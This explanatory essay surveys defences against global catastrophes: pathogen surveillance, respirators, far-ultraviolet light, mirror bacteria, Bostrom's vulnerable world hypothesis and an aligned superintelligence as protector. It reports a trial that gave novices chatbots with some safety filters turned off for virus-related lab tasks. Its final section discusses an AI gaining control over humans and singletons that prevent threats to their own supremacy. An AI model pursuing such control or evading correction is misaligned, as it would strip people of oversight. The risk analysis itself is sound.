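An ordinary diagnostic test checks for a particular microbe, whereas metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample and uses a computer to work out where they came from. Wu and colleagues (2020) used it to identify the COVID-19 virus in fluid from the lungs of a single patient in Wuhan. Nothing in the databases matched the virus exactly, but it was similar enough to known bat viruses that they could recognise it as a new coronavirus. By then, hospitals in the city had already admitted dozens of patients.

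Laboratories could catch an outbreak sooner by routinely sequencing samples, for example from sewage or travellers. Researchers at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American project, proposed looking for any sequence that becomes more common at an exponential rate, whether or not anyone recognises it. If infections double every three days, a virus will be found ten days earlier if it is detected when one person in 10,000 has had it instead of one in 1,000.

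The best evidence that sequencing works comes from hospitals. Benoit and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven years of sequencing on 4,828 samples of spinal fluid, mostly from patients with suspected brain infections. The test detected 63% of infections and was negative for 99.6% of samples without one. In a subset of patients, sequencing alone identified about a fifth of the infections that doctors diagnosed.

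Screening whole populations is harder. At that error rate, testing 10,000 healthy people would give about 40 false alarms every day. In sewage, a new virus might supply only one genetic fragment in ten million, so a laboratory would have to read a billion fragments to see it a hundred times, and reading more fragments costs more money. An early warning also achieves nothing unless governments act on it, and they may hesitate to close schools or airports because of an odd pattern in sewage.

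### Protective equipment

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters the air. The filter doesn't need to be designed for a particular pathogen. N95 respirators, the common American type, must stop at least 95% of the particles that are hardest to catch, though air leaking around the edges lets more through. Under US workplace rules, a properly fitted half-face respirator is assumed to reduce the contaminants the wearer inhales to a tenth, and a full-face one to a fiftieth.

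Trials in ordinary life have found much smaller effects. Abaluck and colleagues (2022) promoted masks in Bangladeshi villages, in a trial with about 342,000 adults. Mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic COVID-19 infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%. The trial measured the effect of persuading another three in ten people to wear a simple mask, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone wore a good respirator.

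Loeb and colleagues (2022) compared N95s with medical masks among 1,009 health workers caring for COVID-19 patients. In the N95 group, 9.3% of workers became infected, compared with 10.5% in the medical mask group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the infected workers may have caught the virus away from patients, since people take off their masks to eat and seldom wear them at home.

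In a very deadly pandemic, people would have far more reason to wear respirators properly. The most important users would be the workers who supply food, water and electricity, because the collapse of these services could kill many people who had survived or avoided the disease. Reusable respirators suit these workers because one can last for months with spare filters, but a country has to buy them in advance. Respirators do not protect against diseases that spread through food, insects or sex.

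### Clean air and far-ultraviolet light

Many of the worst respiratory diseases spread through tiny particles that hang in indoor air. Opening a window, running a fan or filtering the air removes them. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of particles settles at a level inversely proportional to the removal rate, so doubling that rate halves the number of particles everyone inhales.

Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared COVID-19 infections in more than 10,000 classrooms in central Italy. Students in the 316 classrooms with mechanical ventilation had at least a 74% lower risk of infection than other students, and at the highest ventilation rates the reduction was over 80%. The schools with ventilation systems may have differed from the rest in other ways, and there were so few of them that the estimate is uncertain.

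The experimental evidence is stronger for ultraviolet light, which damages a microbe's genetic material so that it cannot multiply. In a hospital in Lima, Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. On alternate days, they turned on ultraviolet lamps near the ward's ceiling and sent the air to a different group of animals. Tuberculosis infected 35% of the animals that breathed untreated air and 9.5% of those that breathed treated air.

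Those lamps have to shine above people's heads, because ordinary germicidal light harms skin and eyes. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometres, and barely gets past the dead outer layer of the skin or the film of tears on the eye. It can still pass through a microbe, which is much smaller than a human cell, so lamps can treat the air people are breathing. Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria continuously in a room-sized chamber and found that far-ultraviolet lamps cut the number of live bacteria in the air by 98.4%. To do as well, ventilation would have had to replace the air an extra 184 times an hour, while hospitals usually manage between six and twelve.

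Results from a chamber may not hold in a school, however, and there is little evidence yet on how many infections far-ultraviolet light prevents among people. The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so the room still needs ventilation. Neither filters nor lamps give much protection when two people talk face to face, because the air passes between them too quickly.

### How partial measures combine

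None of these measures has to be perfect. An outbreak's reproduction number, R, is the average number of people that each infected person infects. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below 1.

Suppose that R is 3 and that two independent measures each halve transmission. R becomes

3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The table starts with 100 infected people and follows the outbreak through ten rounds of transmission, ignoring immunity.

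| Measures in place | R | New infections in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | about 5.9 million |
| One | 1.5 | about 5,800 |
| Both | 0.75 | about 6 |

With both measures, the first 100 people lead to only about 300 further infections in total. One measure alone slows the outbreak but does not stop it, so a government that tried each separately might conclude that neither worked. A more contagious pathogen needs more measures. Gani and Leach (2001) estimated that smallpox would have an R between 3.5 and 6 in a population without immunity. At an R of 6, it would take three measures that each halved transmission to bring R to 0.75.

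Multiplying the effects of several measures works only if each measure reduces all the transmission that the others leave. Suppose that half of all infections happen at home, and that clean air and respirators each halve transmission, but only outside the home. R then falls from 3 to 3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or about 1.9, and the outbreak keeps growing. Even if the two measures stopped every infection outside the home, R would be 1.5. Protecting offices and schools is therefore not enough unless governments also find infected people early and help them isolate from their families.

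### Stopping mirror bacteria before they exist

Some biologists want to ensure that nobody ever creates one kind of pathogen, mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life are chiral, which means they can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. It could not evolve from existing life, since evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse everything at once, but people might one day build it.

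In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that immune systems would struggle to recognise these bacteria, because immune recognition relies on molecules that fit together like a hand and a glove. Experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally kills them. If it failed to kill mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host, whether a human, another animal or a plant.

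Outside the body, viruses that attack bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. It would also have less to eat, because it could not use many of the nutrients that other organisms make. But Adamala and colleagues point out that some common bacteria can live entirely on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions could too.

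The warning about mirror life rests on inference. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in *The Straits Times*, notes that nobody could confirm the worst predictions without creating the organism. Scientists can test how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules, which is much safer and could show whether the fears are exaggerated. The warning is more credible than a typical alarm because most of its signatories were sceptical at first, and some had spent years working towards the technology, as two of them recall in *Think Global Health*.

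The general defences above would give only limited protection against mirror bacteria. A filter would catch them as well as any other bacteria, but nobody can filter the air over forests and farmland. Most antibiotics would not work, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Scientists could probably develop new drugs and vaccines for humans, but protecting every species at risk would likely be impossible. Building a weakness into the bacteria, such as dependence on a nutrient that exists only in laboratories, would not be enough either. Adamala and colleagues expect that mutation or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that someone else could remove it fairly easily.

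Mirror bacteria offer little benefit to weigh against these dangers. They could produce mirror molecules, which can make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make these molecules in other ways. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, but would let research on mirror molecules continue.

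There is still time for such a rule. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators cannot wait for signs of trouble, because containment might be impossible after the first successful experiment.

Institutions have responded quickly to the threat of mirror organisms, though none exist yet. Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris in June 2025 and agreed that scientists could not regulate themselves well enough, according to The Debrief. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks "extraordinarily high" and asked for a global forum to agree on limits. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium,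 and that two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund attempts to create mirror organisms. The US policy of July 2026 also denies federal money to such attempts.

But no binding worldwide ban exists, and much private work falls outside the funding rules. Scientists also disagree about where to set the limit. The work becomes more dangerous as researchers get closer to a complete organism, but many of the early steps also lead to new medicines. The UK Government's *Mirror life* summarises a roundtable of experts who wanted a clear distinction between mirror components and anything that can copy itself. A limit at self-copying organisms would protect useful research, but it might let someone get very close to building one.

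A ban on mirror life may be easier to agree on than nuclear disarmament, since no state has an arsenal to give up and any release could ruin the country that made it. Kalra and colleagues warn that some people may pursue mirror life anyway, because they doubt it is dangerous or believe they can control it as a weapon. They want the United States to work openly with China and to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying. But one state's promise cannot bind the rest, and a ban would have to hold indefinitely, even though the work will probably become easier.

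### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Making a dangerous pathogen takes practical skill as well as information, and much of that skill is hard to learn from a book. AI chatbots answer difficult biology questions well, so researchers have asked whether they also help beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together stood in for making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading chatbots of the time, with some of their safety filters turned off.

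Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the chatbots may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their success. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most.

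Too few people finished the trial for it to settle the question. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result counts against a very large benefit from those chatbots, but it does not show that they had no effect.

The trial is even weaker evidence about newer models. Its chatbots often gave wrong answers on a task that involved analysing genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised systems released since make fewer such errors. People may also have become better at asking chatbots for help. On the other hand, the trial left out some of the hardest parts, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials or join the steps into a complete project.

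Beginners may also be the wrong people to study, because a trained biologist can spot a bad answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues cite other studies in which AI sped up the work of experienced researchers.

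## Worldwide surveillance against unknown dangerous technologies

Biologists recognised the danger of mirror bacteria years before anyone could make them, but other dangerous inventions may come without warning. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would protect humanity against dangerous technologies in general, including those nobody has imagined. He concludes that this would require states able to monitor everyone and stop almost any attempt at mass destruction, and an authority able to make every state do so. He does not recommend such a system, because he deliberately leaves aside most of the arguments against it.

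### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful, or both good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

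His main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If it had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had closed every physics department, the students would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have succeeded.

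Nobody could have known beforehand that nuclear bombs would be hard to make. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. Bombs are expensive because of the material they require.

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

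- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
- No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People and states have many different motives. Most are largely self-interested, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

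### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Bostrom's label | Example | Cause of the devastation |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Easy nukes | Many people can cause mass destruction, and a few want to |
| Type 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful states have strong reasons to attack |
| Type 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people have reasons to do a little harm |
| Type 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden danger that its users overlook |

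A technology can belong to the first type without being extremely easy to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But Bostrom expects that if the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions after one release, some group would destroy civilisation within a few years.

A safe first strike is dangerous because it gives each side an incentive to attack. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so neither superpower could count on being able to retaliate. Whichever side struck first would have survived almost unharmed, and each would have feared that the other was about to strike.

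In the climate example, greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or factory owner does much damage, but each has a reason to keep emitting.

The last type is an accident, such as the strangelet disaster that some people feared from the Brookhaven collider. Bostrom uses the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to illustrate how experts can miss such a danger. The designers predicted an explosion of 6 megatonnes, and at most 8, because they assumed one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. It did, and the yield was 15 megatonnes.

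### The arithmetic of many attackers

Suppose that a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 37%

The yearly risk is therefore about 63%, even though almost all of the million people are harmless. If the police stop a share s of the attempts, the risk falls to 1 − e^(−(1 − s)).

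| Share of attempts stopped | Risk per year | Chance of a century without catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | practically zero |
| 90% | 9.5% | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 99% |

If police stopped 99% of attempts, which would be an extraordinary record for any force, a catastrophe within the century would still be more likely than not. Reducing the risk to 1 in 10,000 a year requires stopping 99.99%. That still leaves a 1% risk per century, which is too high for lasting safety unless it keeps falling. The task also gets harder as a technology spreads. If ten million people had the ability instead of one million, the police would have to stop 99.999% of attempts to keep the risk the same.

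### Why Bostrom turns to policing and world governance

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance.

Restricting all technology would mean ending almost all invention everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and thinks that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up particular lines of research can still make sense. He would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because a slightly lower price for nuclear energy would not make up for easier access to bomb material. But such bans, like control lists for pathogens, cover only dangers that someone has foreseen.

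Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. In the example above, halving the number of people willing to attack would cut the yearly risk from 63% to 39%. But that example assumes about one attempt a year. With ten attempts a year, halving them would still leave the risk above 99%. Nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to many thousands. Having fewer attackers would prevent devastation only if it brought their number below that threshold. Bostrom guesses that halving the number would reduce the overall risk from such technologies by 5% or 10%.

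Motives matter more when only a few states are dangerous. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the states involved were as friendly as Finland and Sweden.

Narrower measures have similar limits. Secrecy tends to fail when many people know the secret. If a hundred scientists each have a 1% chance of publishing it, there is a 63% chance that someone will. Controls on materials don't work if the materials are already in every home. Threats of punishment don't deter someone who is willing to die.

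Preventive policing could stop such people before they attack. It would do little about a safe first strike, where the attackers are states. It might even make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. Preventing a first strike requires an authority that can forbid all states to use the weapon and enforce the ban.

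Some technologies would require both. If police stopped every attempt in most of the world, but 1% of the million dangerous people lived in states that refused to monitor them, those 10,000 people alone would create a yearly risk of 1%. Keeping the yearly risk to 1 in 10,000 would require that no more than 100 of the million live outside the system. Bostrom therefore thinks that a state refusing to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy, would endanger everyone else. One superpower strong enough to impose the scheme in an emergency would satisfy the hypothesis, so the authority need not be a world government with general powers. A good actor could therefore provide this protection, but would first have to gain power over everyone else.

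Bostrom claims that policing and governance together would be enough against most vulnerabilities. The clearest exception is hidden dangers, which he defines as cases in which people would go ahead even if fully coordinated. Even a world authority could therefore approve a fatal experiment.

### The surveillance scheme and its cost

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could be watched at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects suspicious activity, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with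 enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government could misuse the system.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world output. For today's population of roughly 8.3 billion, the total would be $1.16 trillion a year, just under 1% of an output of about $120 trillion. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, and the actual cost would depend heavily on how often the software needs human help. If officers had to spend five minutes a month reviewing each person, the work would require about 4.6 million full-time officers. Bostrom thinks the system might even pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

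A government could not wait until a danger appeared to build a worldwide surveillance system. A laboratory might publish a harmless-looking result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions. The system would then have to be working within days or hours. Bostrom therefore suggests that states might build it in advance but leave most of its powers unused, though he concedes that this would create some of the same dangers as using them.

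### Recognising a danger that nobody understands

Watching everyone is useless if the watchers don't know what to look for. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) describes a hypothetical nineteenth-century military commander visiting the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The commander would see enormous factories processing uranium and could tell from their scale and secrecy that they mattered, but wouldn't know why. An invention that someone could make in a kitchen would not give even those clues.

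Companies that make DNA to order already face the problem of detecting unknown dangers. Members of an industry consortium with about 80% of the market compare orders with a database of known dangerous pathogens. The screening can find a sequence that resembles one in the database, but a truly new pathogen might not resemble any of them.

The monitors could instead investigate anything unusual, but this would produce many false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, there would be 830,000 false alarms a day. If there were one genuine attempt a year, that would be about 300 million false alarms for each genuine attempt. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but a system looking for unknown dangers could have a far worse ratio.

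Nielsen answers that safety depends on whether defenders or attackers understand more. A monitoring agency that employed the best scientists and learned from each minor incident might stay ahead. But it would also collect dangerous knowledge and train people to use it. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation.

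### The risk of permanent tyranny

A government with total surveillance could find its opponents before they organised. If that led to permanent tyranny, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe, the surveillance would have caused the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that past totalitarian regimes had two main weaknesses. Later leaders often lost faith in the system, and both they and their subjects could see that freer countries were richer. A world government would have no freer neighbours. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one.

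If Caplan is right, moving to a single world state adds about 25 percentage points of risk, so it would have to remove more than that to be worthwhile. Suppose that the vulnerable world hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, that devastation would then be certain without a world state, and that one devastation in five would be permanent. A world state that prevented all of this would remove 10 percentage points of existential risk, much less than it added. If every devastation were permanent, it would remove 50 points, and the bargain would look good. (Apart from Caplan's guesses, these figures are invented, and a tyranny that lasted a thousand years might still end.)

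Bostrom's scheme would require only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle interstate disputes that could devastate civilisation, not a single state with unlimited powers. The system could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone saw a recording. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

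These safeguards would protect people only as long as those in power respected them. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that a government might use cameras in homes scrupulously for years, but that the system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if the wrong people took control of it. A world authority would have to prevent such a takeover for as long as the dangerous technology existed, which could be for ever.

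Nielsen asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" can be designed, meaning surveillance that prevents catastrophes while leaving people at least as free as they are now. His best example is a prototype for screening DNA orders. It encrypts each order so that the screening service can check it without being able to read it. Laboratories could also keep encrypted records that an outside authority would unlock only if, for example, a new pathogen appeared. These records would help find a culprit but would not prevent the first attack. Monitoring everything people do is also much harder to limit than checking one kind of order. Nielsen admits that encryption cannot stop someone from demanding the keys by force, and he describes surveillance as an idea of last resort.

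### Whether the hypothesis is true

The case for accepting any of these drawbacks is only as strong as the case for the hypothesis. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Nielsen describes a contrasting "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that any technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or governance. History gives this view some support. Over the past four centuries, technology has made individuals much more powerful, while violence between people has declined. Laws, institutions and cooperation have so far improved fast enough to offset the greater power to do harm.

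Some people also argue that if a simple process could destroy the world, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen replies that only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, whereas scientists who understand the underlying laws can search for a particular effect. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they learned enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that spread across the planet, because magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen has not checked the details, but the example shows how people could live safely in a vulnerable world for a very long time without suspecting that it was vulnerable.

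No experiment could settle the question, because the hypothesis covers every technology people might ever invent. People would learn that a black ball existed if it caused a catastrophe, but they could not infer from a thousand harmless inventions that the next one was safe.

The urn metaphor may also be misleading, because it suggests that each invention is a surprise and that its danger is fixed from the start. Scientists often have some idea of where their research could lead, as those working on mirror bacteria did. The danger of a technology also depends on what else exists. A pathogen that would kill most of one population may be harmless to an immune one. People may therefore be able to make a technology less dangerous before anyone invents it.

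### Defence without a central authority

Bostrom has long recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. The order of invention matters even if people will eventually invent everything possible. A vaccine is far more useful before an outbreak than after it. Bostrom thinks this approach can gain valuable time but will fail if destruction remains easier than defence even with the most advanced technology.

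Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more hopeful. In late 2023 he proposed a strategy called d/acc, which his follow-up essay *d/acc* (2025) defines as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technology in general, but especially technology that helps people protect themselves without giving anyone control over them. According to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, he thinks defence and freedom support each other, because people have less reason to attack when attacks rarely succeed. In 2024 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reported that Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, had launched a programme inspired by d/acc.

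Good defences greatly reduce how much policing is needed. In the example with a million possible attackers, the police had to stop 99.99% of attempts because every attempt that got through caused a catastrophe. Suppose defences such as clean indoor air and respirators kept 99% of the attacks that got past the police from becoming catastrophes. The police would then need to stop only 99% of attempts to reach the same yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. They might manage much of this by watching certain laboratories and suppliers instead of everyone. However, the calculation assumes that policing and defences fail independently, and a strange enough new weapon could defeat both.

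Someone also has to pay for the defences. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when customers can see the danger and suffer from it themselves. After several crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, airlines stopped buying it and rival manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow or falls on other people. Early refrigerators sometimes leaked ammonia and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs, which were safer in the kitchen but damaged the ozone layer. Scientists took decades to discover the damage, and governments needed a treaty to stop it.

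Protection against a future weapon is even harder to sell, because it is a public good and the harm has not happened yet. Nielsen points out that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make it profitable. He suggests taxing companies for the dangers they create, but notes that the tax would be hard to calculate. Recent American administrations' estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide have ranged from under $10 to over $200, and emissions are far easier to measure than the chance that a discovery will lead to a weapon.

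Some technologies might be so destructive that no defence could work. Nielsen calls these "dominant recipes for ruin". One example would be machines that copy themselves and consume everything around them, if they were easy to make. Nielsen sees little protection against such a technology except preventing people from developing it. Defensive technology could give people time to agree on a ban, but somebody would still have to enforce it everywhere.

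## An aligned superintelligence as protector

Some writers hope that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably pursued the aims it ought to have, could protect humanity from every danger, including those nobody has thought of. People would have to solve the very hard problem of alignment, and the AI would then solve the others. Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that superintelligence, if it came first, could spare people the risks from nanotechnology and many other dangers. Yudkowsky (2006) made a similar case in a draft chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and Bostrom returned to the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014).

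### The argument in steps

1. Humans control the fate of other species because of their intelligence. An AI far more intelligent than humans could gain similar control over them, which would be disastrous if its aims conflicted with theirs.
2. Somebody will eventually build such an AI, unless another catastrophe happens first.
3. If the AI is aligned, it can remove most other dangers or stop people from causing them.
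4. Removing the other dangers first would do little to make the AI safe.
5. People should therefore prefer to face the risk from AI before the risks from other dangerous technologies, unless waiting would make the AI much safer.

In support of the first step, Yudkowsky points out that humans had no claws or armour to match those of other animals and won by inventing weapons. He thinks people underestimate AI because the word "intelligence" makes them think of Einstein, when the gap between Einstein and other humans is very small compared with the gap between humans and mice. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues warn in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone, because it might have other uses for the resources people need. In his own chapter, Yudkowsky considers disaster most likely to come from developers who build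 a program that works without understanding why, and who wrongly believe that it will be friendly.

The second step depends on how long the future is. Yudkowsky finds it implausible that humanity could last for thousands or millions of years without any mind exceeding human intelligence. That is a good reason to doubt that a ban could be permanent, but it does not rule out a delay of several decades.

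For the fourth step, Yudkowsky compares AI with molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom and might produce machines that copy themselves. An aligned AI could help people control such machines, but nanotechnology would mainly give people faster computers, which would make AI easier to build but no easier to align. Yudkowsky accepts that more intelligent humans would help substantially with alignment, but he expects AI to arrive before anyone can enhance human intelligence enough.

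### Which technology should come first

Bostrom uses similar reasoning about the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose that superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe when it arrives, and that nanotechnology has a 10% chance. Suppose also that an aligned superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1%. If the AI comes first, the total risk is

1 − 0.80 × 0.99 = 20.8%

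If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive it without the AI's help and then survive the AI as well:

1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28%

Bostrom makes an exception because a later arrival would leave more time to learn how to control the AI. The table again uses invented figures to show how much this matters.

| Order of arrival | Risk from AI | Risk from nanotechnology | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
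| AI first | 20% | 1% | 20.8% |
| Nanotechnology first, and the delay achieves nothing | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| Nanotechnology first, and the delay makes AI safer | 12% | 10% | 20.8% |
| Nanotechnology first, and the delay makes AI much safer | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Nanotechnology first, and faster computers make AI more dangerous | 30% | 10% | 37% |

Facing AI first is better only if the extra time would leave the risk from AI above 12%. Nobody knows how quickly alignment research reduces that risk, so we cannot decide whether to hurry from the argument about order alone.

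A shorter delay is easier to judge. Ord put the existential risk from AI at 1 in 10 over a century and the risk from all dangers at 1 in 6. If the dangers are independent, the risk from everything except AI is about 7.4% per century, or 0.077% a year if spread evenly. Delaying superintelligence by a year would then reduce the total risk if it lowered the risk from AI from 10% to below 9.93%. A year of serious safety research could plausibly achieve that. A fifty-year delay would be harder to justify, especially if other technologies became more dangerous in the meantime.

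*Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes, reports that Bostrom also considers the risks of waiting to be low compared with the risk from AI, and so thinks that fast progress in computer hardware is mostly undesirable. The notes give a counter-argument based on the Great Filter, which is whatever prevents lifeless planets from producing civilisations that spread through space. Such a filter would explain why astronomers see no sign of these civilisations. If the filter lies in our future, AI may be a poor candidate for it because an AI that destroyed its makers could still spread through space, so some other danger may be larger than it looks. But the filter may equally lie in our past, for example in the origin of life.

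People who care mainly about those now alive have more reason to hurry. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If an aligned superintelligence could end ageing and disease, a year's delay would be worthwhile for them only if it lowered the risk from AI by at least about 0.7 percentage points, ten times the reduction calculated from Ord's figures.

Faster AI development would also affect the other risks before any protector existed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the possibility that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. The past century produced penicillin, but also the atomic bomb and biological weapons. If progress were ten times faster, a government that took five years to regulate an invention would by then face fifty years' worth of new ones. The AI systems that come just before superintelligence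 could therefore speed up nanotechnology too, so a plan to develop superintelligence first might result in both arriving together.

### Singletons

To protect people from one another, the AI would need power over them. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

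A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligence could be one too. Bostrom even counts a universal moral code, if it tells people to favour those who obey it and so gives outsiders a reason to join. A superintelligence might leave nearly all decisions to people and enforce only a few background rules, so quietly that people hardly noticed it. A world government would not be a singleton if independent colonies in space could defy it.

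All singletons can solve problems of coordination. They can end arms races, for instance, or stop rival settlers from burning up the resources of space in a race to claim them. This ability requires unity, which great intelligence can't replace. A world government of ordinary humans could dismantle every nuclear weapon, but a brilliant adviser to one of nine nuclear states could not. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that a patient and careful singleton with no intelligent opponents would need only fairly modest abilities to survive and eventually settle much of the universe. For many dangers, the absence of opponents may matter more than the singleton's intelligence.

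Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. One reason he gives is the long trend from small bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international organisations. But that trend has not produced a world government, and he notes that some technologies, such as encryption, could make central control harder.

### The need for a decisive lead

How many developers would have to get alignment right? Yudkowsky's answer depends on how much damage one bad system could do.

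- If a majority of friendly AIs could contain the unfriendly ones, most developers would have to succeed.
- If the first superintelligence could prevent all later ones from becoming a threat, only the first developer would have to succeed.
- If any unfriendly AI could destroy the world whatever the others did, every developer would have to succeed, for ever.

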